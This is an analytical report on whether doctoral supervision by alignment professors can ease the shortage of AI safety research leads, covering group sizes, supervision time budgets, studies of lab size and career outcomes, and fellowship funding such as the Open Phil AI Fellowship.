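# Doctoral supervision as a source of alignment research leads

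## What is a research lead, and how does a doctorate train one?

Alignment research is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. People do it in AI companies, nonprofits, government bodies and universities, often in teams where one or two people choose what to study and the rest write code, run experiments or work out proofs. Organisations in the field report that many talented junior researchers want to join them, but that people who can direct those researchers are scarce.

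Universities train people to direct research through the doctorate (PhD), a degree that a student earns by doing original research under a professor's supervision. A professor who works on alignment therefore trains researchers as well as publishing papers, and some of those researchers later run their own projects. Whether more such professors would do much to ease the shortage of research leads depends on how many of their students go on to run projects, and how soon.

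### Leads, contributors and managers

*More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, by Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, defines a research lead as someone who generates and filters research ideas and decides how to respond to results. The essay mostly gives the opinions of Adam Gleave, who took his doctorate at Berkeley and now runs FAR.AI, an alignment research nonprofit. He adapted the term from Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. For example, when an experiment fails, the research lead has to judge whether the idea was wrong or the test was poor, and whether the idea is worth another three months of work.

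Elsewhere in the essay, leads also supervise junior researchers working on the lead's own research direction. A research lead is therefore someone who generates and selects research ideas, decides how to respond to results, and directs other people's work on those ideas.

A research contributor carries out ideas that somebody else chose. The typical example is a research engineer in a company laboratory, who may well be a better programmer than the person setting the direction. A research lead is distinguished by the ability to build a research agenda, a connected programme of questions with some argument for why these ones come first. Leads also need enough technical skill to get a project done (programming for experimental work, stronger mathematics for theory), but this doesn't set them apart from contributors. Gleave and colleagues think people learn to build an agenda by working on many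 projects and seeing which ideas fail, and doubt that anyone can learn it by setting out to be an "ideas person".

Research managers are easy to confuse with research leads because both supervise people. According to 80,000 Hours' careers newsletter *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), based on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of the training programme MATS, research managers are hard to find, but a very good one need not be a great researcher, and former project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. Such a manager keeps a project and its people on course but does not choose the research question.

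No public record shows who is good at choosing questions, so anyone counting leads has to count posts instead. Three kinds of post qualify:

- a professor with a research group;
- the leader of a team or a research agenda in a company, a nonprofit or a government body;
- the founder of a research organisation.

The post someone holds is a rough proxy for whether they are a research lead. Company laboratories often set their agendas from the top down, as Gleave and colleagues point out, so some team leaders there are carrying out their superiors' plans. A founder may give up research for fundraising within a year. Counting posts also misses scientists who have no team or title but whose ideas other groups take up.

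### The evidence that leads are scarce

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *AI safety talent needs in 2026*, a study by MATS Research, which runs the MATS programme. John Teichman wrote the study and conducted its 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. He spoke to hiring managers, research leads and funders, most of whom led a team or programme, had founded an organisation or did hiring for one. They worked at AI companies, think tanks, grantmakers, government bodies, and nonprofit and for-profit safety organisations. MATS chose them based on its own understanding of the field. Most of the interviews were about technical safety, and fewer were about governance.

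The interviewees described a field with many capable newcomers and too few seniors to bring them on. Even where an organisation has the money to hire, each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the mentoring falls. Organisations respond by hiring only people who need very little supervision, which in practice means experienced researchers who can set an agenda and work alone from the start. That is sensible for each employer and bad for the field, since the organisations best placed to turn juniors into seniors decline to take them on. (At some of the larger organisations the obstacle was duller: they had room to supervise more people, and internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring.)

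MATS Research calls "research taste" perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. It means spotting promising directions, giving a project a sensible scope and setting priorities without constant guidance, which is close to the definition of a research lead. It is also hard to observe. Interviewees complained that three-month training projects are often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who performs well under close supervision. A doctorate at least gives a supervisor several years to tell the difference.

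MATS calls the study "a synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study". It has no count of unfilled posts and rarely gives the number of interviewees who held a particular view. MATS also trains researchers, so it has an interest in the conclusion that the field needs more training. When a reader asked how well the predictions in the 2024 edition had held up, the reply was that MATS had not explicitly checked.

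The findings are also mixed on what kind of senior person is missing. Technical organisations currently have a strong preference for "Iterators", the study's word for researchers who quickly run experiments on an established agenda. An Iterator is closer to a contributor than to a lead. Most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who create new research paradigms, to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. So organisations report a shortage of supervisors now, but the shortage of agenda-setters is largely a forecast. A research lead needs both abilities, but an employer who wants a supervisor may not be looking for someone to set an agenda.

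Other reports agree with MATS without adding much independent support. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, from BlueDot, which runs introductory courses in the field, draws on conversations with hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications. They said the hardest people to find were those who can own and lead work independently and who care deeply about AI risk. BlueDot's composite profile of a research lead describes a recognised expert who can take a study from question to publication and whose questions open up new directions. But its profiles of senior engineers, communicators and policy staff are similar, so its evidence points to a general shortage of experienced people. Kidd, the source for 80,000 Hours, helped to guide and edit the MATS study, so his account is hardly independent of it.

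Research leads are probably scarce, but the size of the shortage is unknown. If research managers can take over part of the supervision, existing leads could oversee more work, which may reduce the need for new leads.

### How a doctorate works

Details differ by country and department, but the American version is a good place to start because so much of it depends on the individual professor. *Getting a Computer Science PhD in the USA*, a guide by a professor who had read thousands of applications by 2021, describes the usual course. A student can apply straight from a four-year bachelor's degree, normally around December for entry the following year. The graduate school formally admits the student, but the department's professors make the decision, and they are often choosing students they will supervise themselves.

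Professors have reason to choose students carefully, because taking one on in effect means agreeing to raise the money to support them. Supporting one student for about five years cost roughly $300,000 when the guide was written, in 2021 and 2022. The student received only part of that, about $30,000 before tax for the academic year. The money can come as a fellowship, which carries the fewest duties, or as pay for work. A research assistantship usually ties the student to a particular project or grant, and a teaching assistantship involves marking and helping with classes.

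The first years mix courses and exams with research that somebody else has designed. Gleave and colleagues write that many well-run groups have an apprentice system, in which new students work closely with older students or postdocs (researchers with a doctorate and a temporary post). Students at this stage are learning to build an experiment and write it up, and the project need not involve safety. After a year or two they should move on to their own ideas, and later try to combine them into a research agenda. The degree ends with a thesis, a long piece of original work that the student defends before examiners. By then, the student should be able to conceive a research project and carry it out alone.

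In their essay, Gleave and colleagues argue that students become leads mostly through feedback. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell straight away whether it is promising. A student who brings an idea to every weekly meeting therefore gets a judgement each week, along with the reasoning behind it. Over five years, that adds up to a couple of hundred judgements, compared with about ten from testing ideas one at a time. A supervisor's judgement is only a prediction, though, and a student who learns to reproduce it will also reproduce its mistakes. To counter this, Gleave and colleagues recommend learning to predict the judgements of as many good researchers as possible. They see a student starting to disagree with their supervisor as a sign that the student is on the way to becoming a lead.

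Supervisors provide only some of the training. Replying to a reader who thought that many doctorates teach bad methods, Gleave listed classes, fellow students, senior postdocs and peer review as further sources of mentorship. He credited the doctorate with instilling basic habits such as comparing a new method against a baseline and repeating an experiment with different random starting values.

In an ordinary doctorate, students learn to predict whether a project will work but learn very little about judging whether the result would make AI safer. Gleave and colleagues make an exception for programmes where other students or academics care about alignment, because students there get practice arguing about it. A doctorate in an alignment group therefore trains students differently from an ordinary doctorate in machine learning.

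European programmes are officially shorter. The University of Oxford's *DPhil in Computer Science* (DPhil is Oxford's name for the PhD) is expected to take three to four years and combines individual supervision with a selection of lecture courses. Students must pass two reviews, each of which normally includes an interview with two assessors other than the supervisor. The second review, confirmation of status, takes place within nine terms, or three years, of admission. Oxford expects students to submit the thesis within four years of admission. The American guide gives a typical time of about six years, with no fixed limit.

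Practice across Europe is looser than the Oxford rules. Marti and Peneoasu (2025), in *Doctoral education in Europe today*, surveyed 217 universities for the European University Association. Europe's common principles for doctoral education recommend three to four years, but only 40% of universities reported that their full-time doctoral graduates take that long on average, down from 51% in the 2017–18 survey. Another 28% gave an average of four and a half years, and 26% gave five years or more. Part of the remaining gap with the United States exists only because many European countries expect applicants to have a master's degree already, which usually takes one to two years. The two routes can take a similar amount of time when counted from the bachelor's degree. But a professor's output depends on how long each student occupies a place in the group, and European students do move through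 faster.

Funding and control over admissions also differ between Europe and the United States. Asked to name up to four of the most important sources of doctoral funding, 80% of the European universities chose their own funds, 71% a national funding agency and 42% the European Union's research programme. European supervisors have less say in admissions than they once had. In 2025 a third of the universities reported that supervisors help select candidates, down from 57% in the earlier survey, while 68% reported that faculties, departments or similar units do. An American professor who wants another student mainly has to find the money, while a European one may first need a university or funding agency to open a position. Marti and Peneoasu's figures cover every subject and count universities rather than students, so they may not describe computer science well.

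### From professors to research leads

Because the choice of problems matters so much, the supply of leads through this route starts with alignment professors. An alignment professor is a tenured or tenure-track academic, or the equivalent outside North America, whose group works mainly on alignment or AI safety and who may supervise doctoral students. (A tenure-track post leads, after a probationary period, to a permanent professorship.)

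Over any chosen period, each of these professors brings some number of students to graduation. That number depends on how many students the professor supervises at once, how long they take and how many of them finish. Some graduates then go on working on AI safety, and their proportion is the retention share. Of the graduates who stay, some reach one of the three kinds of post within a stated number of years, and their proportion is the lead share. Multiplying these quantities together gives the number of leads:

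**research leads = alignment professors × graduates per professor × retention share × lead share among those retained**

Because the quantities multiply, increasing any one of them by a given percentage raises the result by the same percentage if the others stay constant, but they may not. A professor who doubles the size of a group has half as much time for each student. If the judgement that makes a lead comes from frequent feedback, the lead share could fall as the number of graduates rises. The interviewees said that the quality of mentoring in AI safety organisations drops once a senior researcher takes on too many juniors, and this plausibly applies to professors too.

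The product also overstates what the professors add, because it includes people who would have become research leads anyway, through a job in industry or under a supervisor in another field. It leaves out the students whom some graduates go on to train as alignment professors themselves. This omission lowers the estimate, but only over long periods, because those graduates must first finish a doctorate and get an academic appointment.

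## How many doctoral students can one alignment professor supervise?

One alignment professor can probably supervise about six doctoral students at a time, with a likely range of four to eight. This estimate is a judgement based on averages for the whole of computing, a few research groups' web pages and some arithmetic about professors' hours. Group size here means the number of doctoral students a professor supervises at a given time, and supervision throughput means the number the professor brings to graduation each year.

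### The average across computing

The best statistics come from the Computing Research Association's yearly Taulbee Survey of North American computing departments that award doctorates. For the *Taulbee Survey 2025*, 141 of the 226 departments and schools invited sent in data, all but eight of them in the United States. The enrolment and degree figures are for the academic year 2024–25.

The survey gives throughput directly. According to the Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, the median programme awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025, or one every two years and a bit. To get from there to group size, one needs to know how many students are enrolled for each one who graduates. The association has a set of 63 departments that reported every year from 2020 to 2025. Those departments had 10,056 doctoral students in computer science and awarded 1,351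 doctorates, a ratio of 7.4 to 1. Hence:

**0.45 doctorates per professor per year × 7.4 enrolled students per doctorate ≈ 3.3 students per professor**

This is a slightly rough inference because it multiplies a median across programmes by a ratio of totals. Dividing students by professors is more direct. The 141 departments had 19,052 doctoral students, and the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Demographics* counts 4,791 assistant, associate and full professors, which gives 4.0 students per professor. Some departments may have filled in one part of the questionnaire and skipped the other, so the decimal place isn't reliable, but the average is clearly between three and four.

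The same departments took in 3,140 new doctoral students, or about two for every three professors. So the average professor takes on a new student roughly every 18 months.

This average is probably too low for an active AI group. The 4,791 include professors who have mostly stopped doing research, who arrived last year and have barely begun to recruit, or who work in areas where two students is a normal group. An alignment professor, by definition, runs a research group. AI and machine learning also account for the largest share of new computing doctorates.

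Students are also concentrated in prestigious universities. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) cites an estimate that the most prestigious fifth of US computing programmes had 50.8% of all grant-funded computing graduate students in 2017. That is about four times as many students per programme as in the other four-fifths. The gap per professor must be smaller, since prestigious departments tend to employ more professors.

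An average across professors also understates the size of the group that a typical student belongs to. In a hypothetical department of ten professors with groups of 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 8 and 15, the average professor has four students. But 15 of the 40 students are in the largest group, and the average student is in a group of 8.7. An average of four students and an impression that AI groups have eight or nine could therefore both describe the same department.

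### Counting alignment groups

It would be better to count the doctoral students in alignment professors' own groups. A fair count would include every current doctoral student listed on each professor's public page on a stated date, and leave out postdocs, master's students and visitors. A student with two supervisors would count as half a student for each, because counting that student twice can substantially inflate the average. For example, if ten professors have 40 students between them, and 20 of those students are supervised by two of the ten, the group pages would list 60 names, or six per professor, when the true figure is four.

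The available web pages are too incomplete to give a median number of doctoral students per professor. The home page of Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, doesn't list his students. Mila's profile of an alignment professor in Montreal, *Portrait of David Scott Krueger*, listed one current doctoral student in March 2026, but that list is probably incomplete. Some pages are also badly out of date. In September 2026, the *Our People* page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where several alignment researchers trained, still listed one professor's July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming.

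A more usable list is on *Our Group*, the page of a group working on reinforcement learning, game theory and large-scale AI alignment. In May 2026 the page listed three doctoral students and two postdocs. One of the students started in 2023 and the other two in 2024, so the group may still be growing. If it took one new student a year and each stayed six years, it would level off at six doctoral students.

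For comparison, Chandar Lab, a Montreal group that works on AI but not mainly on alignment, lists at least six doctoral students on its *People* page. Three of them have a named co-supervisor, so those six count as 4.5 students if each shared student counts as half.

The two alignment groups therefore have one and three students, though the count of one is doubtful. A working figure of six is consistent with these pages, but so is four. The main reasons for using six are the computing average, which an active group should exceed, and the limits on a professor's time.

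### What limits the size of a group

A shortage of applicants does not limit supervision at well-known universities. The departments in the Taulbee survey received 47,267 doctoral applications and made 5,955 offers, though many people apply to several places, so the odds for any one person are better than that. On his home page, Hadfield-Menell tells prospective students that so many get in touch that he typically cannot meet them outside the standard admissions process. The National Academies study committee concluded that computing programmes would admit more people if they had the funding and the faculty to train them. It added that many students apply only to the top programmes, which may leave places unused elsewhere. An alignment professor at a less prestigious university could have time to spare and too few strong applicants.

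Money limits how many students a professor can support and, in groups that experiment on large models, how much computing is available. If a group has a fixed allocation of processors, doubling the number of students halves each student's share. Students who wait weeks for a run to finish have fewer results to discuss with their supervisor, however many meetings they get. Theory students need little computing, so a theoretical group could grow further on the same budget.

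Departments may also restrict admissions. In the association's set of 63 departments, the number of new computer science doctoral students fell from 1,714 in 2021 to 1,446 in 2025, with most of the fall in the last year. The AAU, a group of leading North American research universities, links cuts in graduate admissions to declining and unpredictable federal research funding. Part of the fall may reflect a smaller faculty. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that the number of tenure-track professors fell at every rank in 2025, by between 1% and 7%. But the number of new students fell by 15% that year, so the average professor probably took on fewer. A department under this pressure may refuse to admit another student even when a professor has the time and money to supervise one.

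Outside jobs also limit supervision, and alignment professors are especially likely to have them because organisations short of research leads would like to hire them. Jacob Steinhardt is an assistant professor at Berkeley and, according to MATS's *Jacob Steinhardt*, also the founder and chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. Pieter Abbeel, another Berkeley professor and a member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, worked as a research scientist at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017 while holding his university post. Across computing, the association attributes only 7.5% of reported faculty losses to moves into industry, but that figure doesn't include professors who take leave or work part-time for a company. An alignment professor who does either still counts as one but has much less time for students.

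### A weekly time budget

The number of doctoral students a professor can supervise depends on how much time each one needs. The hours in the following example are assumptions, averaged over the year, and a reader who knows a particular department can replace them.

Suppose a professor works 50 hours a week, and that 30 of those hours go on work that doesn't depend on the number of students:

- 12 hours of teaching;
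- 10 hours of committees, reviewing and administration;
- 6 hours of the professor's own reading and research;
- 2 hours for a meeting of the whole group.

Each student then needs another two and a half hours: one hour for an individual meeting, 45 minutes for reading drafts and results, 15 minutes for messages and reference letters, and 30 minutes for the student's share of the grant writing and reporting that pays for the place.

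| Hours per week | 4 students | 8 students | 15 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that doesn't depend on group size | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Individual meetings | 4 | 8 | 15 |
| Reading drafts and results | 3 | 6 | 11.25 |
| Messages and letters | 1 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Grant writing and reporting | 2 | 4 | 7.5 |
| **Total** | **40** | **50** | **67.5** |

On these assumptions, the largest group a professor can supervise alone is:

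**(50 − 30) ÷ 2.5 = 8 students**

A professor with four students has ten spare hours a week, and could use them to double each student's supervision time or to do other work. A professor with 15 students would have to work 67.5 hours a week to give each of them the two hours that students in a group of eight get. Some professors may do that, but most would cut something. If this professor worked 50 hours and still raised the money for everyone, 12.5 hours would be left for supervision, or 50 minutes per student each week for meetings, reading and messages.

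In a group of 15, individual meetings would probably drop to one every two weeks. According to Gleave and colleagues, a student hears a couple of hundred judgements from a supervisor over five years. Meeting half as often would cut that to about a hundred. The student would be worse off, but would still get far more feedback than by testing ideas alone.

The limit depends considerably on the 30 hours of other work. A professor who spends ten hours a week at a company or nonprofit has time for four students instead of eight. Halving the teaching would raise the limit from eight to ten, as would a hypothetical fellowship scheme that removed all of the grant writing. On these numbers, a university might improve supervision most by keeping its alignment professors from taking second jobs, though some might leave as a result.

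### Do students from larger groups do worse?

The time budget shows that students in large groups get less of the professor's attention, but it doesn't show whether this harms them. *Academic mentees succeed in big groups, but thrive in small groups* (Xing, Fan and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of the question, though it covers chemistry, physics and neuroscience rather than computing. It links a volunteer-edited family tree of academic supervision to a publication database, giving a dataset of 309,654 scientists and about 9.2 million papers, and compares the later careers of people trained in large and small groups.

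The study uses an unusual measure of group size. For each trainee, it counts everyone the same mentor trained from five years before the trainee's graduation to five years after, including postdocs. A group of 12 by this measure would have about seven people at any one time if each stayed for six years. The quarter of each year's graduates with the most fellow trainees count as coming from big groups, and the quarter with the fewest as coming from small ones. A trainee "survives" in academia by having at least one recorded trainee of their own within 25 years, so the study follows only people who graduated by 1995.

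Trainees from big groups were much less likely to survive in academia. In physics in 1990, the survival rate was 61% for small groups and 33% for big ones, according to Physics World's *Early-career researchers in large research groups are more likely to leave academia*. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern at institutions of different prestige in *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups*, the version published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to Slashdot's *Study Reveals Lab Size Impacts PhD Students' Academic Careers*, which summarises a *Nature* news report, this version covered 1.5 million scientists and found that survival was 38–48% lower in large groups between the 1980s and 1995.

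Survivors from big groups, however, did better than survivors from small ones. They had more citations per year and more trainees, and a larger share of them were among the most-cited scientists in their field. Among all chemistry and physics graduates from 1990 to 1995, including those who later dropped out, people from big groups were more likely to train five or more people. In neuroscience, big groups did not overtake small ones in this way.

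Xing and colleagues think the cause is the mentor's attention. They have some evidence for this:

- Trainees of mentors who published more were less likely to survive.
- In big groups, the trainees who survived had written more papers with the mentor during their training than those who dropped out.
- In small groups, where mentors presumably spread their time more evenly, the survivors and dropouts had written similar numbers of papers with the mentor.

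These findings could also arise if busy professors spot the most promising students early and choose to write papers with them. To address such alternatives, the study matched trainees from big and small groups on factors such as the mentor's publications, citations and career stage and the trainee's own early publications. Belonging to a big group still predicted lower survival, more strongly than any other variable. But the matching did not account for how able the students were when they arrived or what they wanted to do afterwards. A chemistry student who plans to work for a drug company, for example, may well prefer a big laboratory with industrial contacts. A trainee's early publications also depend partly on supervision, so matching on them may hide some of the effect of group size.

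Part of the result could also come from which students the volunteers who edit the family tree choose to record. When a professor trained only one or two people, volunteers may be more likely to record those who became academics, which would make small groups look better than they were. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that some relationships are missing, and therefore chose the three fields with the best coverage.

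The success of trainees who stay in academia is even harder to interpret. If a third of trainees from big groups stay, compared with three-fifths from small groups, those who stay from big groups are probably more highly selected. They would then have better records on average even if both kinds of group taught equally well.

The study is good evidence that people from big groups were less likely to become academics with trainees of their own. It is weak evidence that poor supervision was the reason, because it does not separate the effect of supervision quality from the effect of how students were selected. Its main comparison also doesn't measure completion rates, since it starts with people who finished their training.

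For alignment, the biggest problem is how survival is defined. Someone who leaves university to run a research team at a company would normally count as a dropout, even though that job is one of those that qualify a person as a research lead. Of the people who received US computing doctorates in 2025 and whose jobs were known, 61.7% went into industry, according to the Computing Research Association. A study that counts nearly all of them as dropouts is little use for estimating how many lead research.

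Even taken at face value, the results don't imply that small groups produce more academics in total. At the physics rates, a small group that trained four people over the period would produce 2.4 academics (4 × 0.61), and a big one that trained 12 would produce 4.0 (12 × 0.33). The big group would have three times as many trainees but produce 62% more academics. If research leads follow a similar pattern, a professor who expands a group will usually train more leads, but not in proportion to the extra students. A student choosing a supervisor should care about the rates, while a funder who wants as many leads as possible should care more about the totals.

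Some students may also benefit from less attention. *Exaptation* (2024), a study of how trainees become independent of their mentors, notes that close collaboration can support students but can also make them dependent and narrow their horizons. Kellogg Insight, a publication of Northwestern University's business school, describes research in which protégés did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors. Neither source shows that neglect produces independence, and students in small groups can also choose new topics. But a research lead must eventually stop relying on the supervisor's judgement, so the best amount of supervision is probably lower in the fifth year than in the first. A professor with students at different stages could therefore manage a somewhat larger group than the time budget allows, by spending more than two hours a week on the beginners and less on the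 others.

### Sharing the supervision

Large groups usually work because the professor shares the supervision with others. Postdocs can take over much of the routine work. They often know the current tools better than the professor does, and most have no courses to teach.

If the professor in the time budget has two postdocs who see the students every week and read their first drafts, the professor can meet each student once a fortnight and read only the later drafts. This cuts the professor's time per student from two and a half hours a week to one and a half. Each postdoc also needs two hours of the professor's time a week for meetings and funding. That leaves 16 hours for students, enough for ten or eleven of them. With 15 students, the professor would still have to work 56.5 hours a week, which is long but possible.

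Most computing professors don't have a postdoc to help them. The Computing Research Association counted 532 postdocs in the departments that employed the 4,791 professors, or about one for every nine. Some alignment professors have many more. The Center for Human-Compatible AI lists five postdocs who work with Stuart Russell at Berkeley, though some entries on the page are old and a few of the five may have left. A professor with five postdocs could run a much larger doctoral group than average, or could hire postdocs instead of students, since both use the same money and time. An experienced postdoc may also be closer to becoming a research lead than a new student is.

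Senior students can do some of this work as well, which takes almost none of the professor's time. An older student can show a newcomer how to set up an experiment and spot an obvious bug. The older student loses some research time but gets practice in directing someone else's work, which is part of what defines a research lead. Students get little of this help or practice in a group of only two or three, particularly if they all started at about the same time. This is a reason to think that the best group size for training leads is larger than the one that gives each student the most of the professor's time.

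When a postdoc or older student stands in for the professor, students mostly miss out on the professor's judgement about which problems are worth working on. A postdoc can tell a student why an experiment failed, but has seen far fewer projects succeed or fail over ten years. Postdocs also have their own publications to look after, and they leave after a few years, often in the middle of a student's doctorate. A professor who has met a student twice a month will write a less specific reference letter than one who has argued with them every week. Students who had too little of the professor's time may be able to partly make up for it during a postdoc. Xing and colleagues cite earlier work which found that postdoctoral mentors mattered more than doctoral ones to whether someone stayed in academia and trained others.

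Co-supervision by a second professor avoids most of these losses, because the student gets two experienced judges. The National Academies' *The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (2019), a report on mentoring in science, engineering and medicine, points to growing research suggesting that arrangements other than one mentor with one student may benefit both sides. NERDS, the Copenhagen research group of Roberta Sinatra, who worked on the group-size study, describes itself as fairly big, with several mentors who are each not too busy. That would keep the advantages of a large group, such as having many colleagues to learn from, without making everyone compete for one person's time. The idea is attractive, but the group-size study did not test it. The family tree records only formal supervision, so it misses most of the help that students get from anyone else.

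Whether co-supervision adds capacity depends on the second supervisor's field. Two alignment professors who share eight students add no capacity, and may spend more time in total because both attend some of the same meetings. If the second supervisor comes from another part of machine learning, the alignment professor can save up to half the time on each student and take on more of them. The other professor may also have a grant or an admission place that the alignment professor lacks. But this colleague may have no view on whether a student's results would make AI safer, so the alignment professor would have to teach students to judge that in whatever time is left.

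## How do fellowships pay for doctoral students, and do they add places?

A professor who has time for another doctoral student still needs five or six years of funding for that student. AI safety funders have offered this through fellowships, which pay a named student's stipend, and often tuition, in place of the supervisor's grants or the student's teaching work. Two of these programmes have together supported about 52 students since 2018. Probably well under half of those awards created a doctoral place that would not otherwise have existed.

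### Who pays for an ordinary doctorate

Most American doctoral students in computing are funded by several sources during their degree. At UT Austin, most computer science doctoral students get five years of support from a mix of fellowships, research assistantships and teaching assistantships, according to the department's *Cost and Aid*. MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science funds students for the whole programme if they make good progress, and its *Funding Your Graduate PhD Degree* (2023) lists the same sources.

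Sources of doctoral funding differ mainly in who controls the money. Supervisors pay research assistants from their grants, so they decide whether a student is the best use of the money. Departments pay teaching assistants and need only enough of them to staff their classes. Universities, government agencies and charities award fellowships, and a student who wins one from outside the university brings the money with them. In Britain the usual arrangement is a studentship, in which the government's research funder, UKRI, gives a university a training grant and the university chooses the students.

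The table shows what one student costs for a year at 2026–27 prices.

| | MIT, outside fellowship | MIT, professor's grant | Glasgow, UKRI studentship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stipend | $52,764 | $51,226 | £21,805 |
| Tuition | $66,720 | $30,024 | £5,238 |
| Health insurance | $5,148 | $0 | none |
| **Total** | **$124,632** | **$81,250** | **£27,043** |

The tuition figure for MIT comes from Global Scholarships, a website for applicants, and covers nine months. MIT's *Schedule of Fees 2026-2027* (2026) lists another $23,055 for the summer, but MIT pays that itself for research students who aren't taking courses. The fellowship stipend and the insurance premium are MIT's own rates.

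When an MIT professor pays a research assistant from a grant, the university covers 55% of the student's tuition and pays the health premium, according to MIT's *Research Assistant Tuition Subsidy FAQ*. MIT's *FAQ* on stipends set the minimum stipend for research assistants at $51,226 for 2025–26. A letter in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), defending the university's position, put it at about the same level in September 2026.

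The grant column leaves out overhead, the charge that universities add to grants for buildings and administration. If a grant paid 50% overhead on the stipend but none on tuition, the professor would need about $107,000 a year. The Glasgow column comes from the University of Glasgow's *UKRI Fee and Stipend Levels*. It leaves out research expenses and the higher fee for overseas students.

MIT is an expensive example, where five years on an outside fellowship would cost about $623,000. UNC Computer Science's *Student Compensation* lists costs totalling $65,879 for a research assistant at the University of North Carolina, a public university, in 2023–24. Five years at that rate would cost about $330,000, close to the $300,000 in the American guide to computing doctorates. Four years in Glasgow would cost about £108,000.

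### The AI safety fellowships

Open Philanthropy, a large funder that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, ran the Open Phil AI Fellowship from 2018 to 2022. According to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), each fellow received, each year through the fifth year of the doctorate, a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 in research support, and tuition and fees.

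| Class | Fellows | Total award | Average per fellow | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | $178,000 | more than 180 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | $291,000 | more than 175 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | $230,000 | more than 380 |
| 2021 | 4 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 | 397 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | $167,000 | not stated |
| **All** | **40** | **$8,710,000** | **$218,000** | |

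The totals are Open Philanthropy's latest. Good Ventures, the foundation of Open Philanthropy's main donors, gives the early class sizes and applicant numbers in *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* and its counterparts for 2019 and 2020.

Records of the 2021 class differ. Good Ventures recorded five fellows and $1.3 million, while Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* now gives totals of four fellows and $1.0 million but profiles five people. Most likely, one fellow gave up the award and Open Philanthropy corrected the total but left the profile in place. The $300,000 difference is roughly what one fellow cost. Open Philanthropy described its totals as estimates that it might update, and it also raised the 2018 figure from $1,135,000. The later count is therefore better, though the average per fellow is about the same in both.

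These averages are too low for five full years of support. A fellow cost at least $50,000 a year before tuition, so if tuition was $30,000, the 2020 average of $230,000 would have lasted less than three years. Many fellows were already partway through a doctorate when they won. Adam Gleave, for example, was in his fifth year when he joined the 2022 class. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* says another funder paid half the cost of five of that class's eleven fellows, which also lowers its average. Counting those five as half-fellows raises the average to about $216,000.

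The other funder was the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI. Its Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship, named after a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, covers five years of tuition and fees. According to FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, it also provides a $40,000 annual stipend in the United States, Britain and Canada, and a $10,000 fund for research expenses. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Future of Life Fellowships Announcement* (2021) described the $10,000 as a yearly sum when the programme began, but the current terms mention only a single fund.

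In October 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) listed 17 technical doctoral fellows: eight in the 2022 class, two in each of the next three classes, and three in the 2026 class. An August version of the list had 15 fellows, one of whom has since moved from the 2023 class to the 2026 class. Five of the 17 are the fellows whose costs Open Philanthropy shared, so the two programmes supported 52 different people (40 + 17 − 5).

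FLI gives no total cost. Five years of MIT tuition at the current rate, plus a $40,000 annual stipend, would cost about $534,000 before research expenses. The stipend would be $12,764 a year below MIT's standard rate for fellows, and the professor or department would presumably have to make up the difference.

FLI took no applications in autumn 2026. It says it is reassessing the programme's direction and has no timetable for reopening it.

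The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems cooperate with each other and with people. For 2026 it chose 14 doctoral fellows from 240 applicants, but most of them will not receive living costs. According to *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, all the fellows get yearly budgets for conferences, computing and similar expenses. Only the "Scholars", who ranked in the top 1% of applicants (two or three people, if that is literal), get up to $40,000 a year towards living expenses, for up to three years. The terms were more generous in the programme's first year, when the foundation offered up to $40,000 a year for living costs, plus tuition for students who needed it, for as long as the doctorate lasted.

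### What other funders pay for now

Coefficient Giving now supports individual doctorates through its *Career development and transition funding*, which also pays for internships, independent study and career changes. The number of awards isn't fixed. Applicants have to show that the money would make a difference, either because they can't find enough elsewhere or because their existing funding restricts their research topic or requires teaching. Coefficient Giving warns that it may turn down promising people who already have equivalent support. An open fellowship without this requirement is more likely to pay for students whom a university would have funded anyway.

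Even with the rule, a grant doesn't necessarily create a place. One recipient, Cecil Abungu, used his for a Cambridge doctorate on law and AI. He said that without the grant he would probably have had to do other work to finance the doctorate, so it seems to have given him more time to study.

There is money for more fellowships. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* puts that team's 2025 grants at more than $150 million. Five per cent of that would pay for about 60 students for a year, even at MIT's full price.

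The safety fellowships at OpenAI and Anthropic last months rather than years. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes a six-month programme, from September 2026 to February 2027, with a stipend and access to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's lasts four months and does not require a doctorate. According to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial guide, it pays $3,850 a week, or about $65,000 over four months, which is more than MIT's annual stipend. A doctoral student could perhaps do either during a leave of absence, but neither would fund a degree. They may also attract people who would otherwise have started a doctorate.

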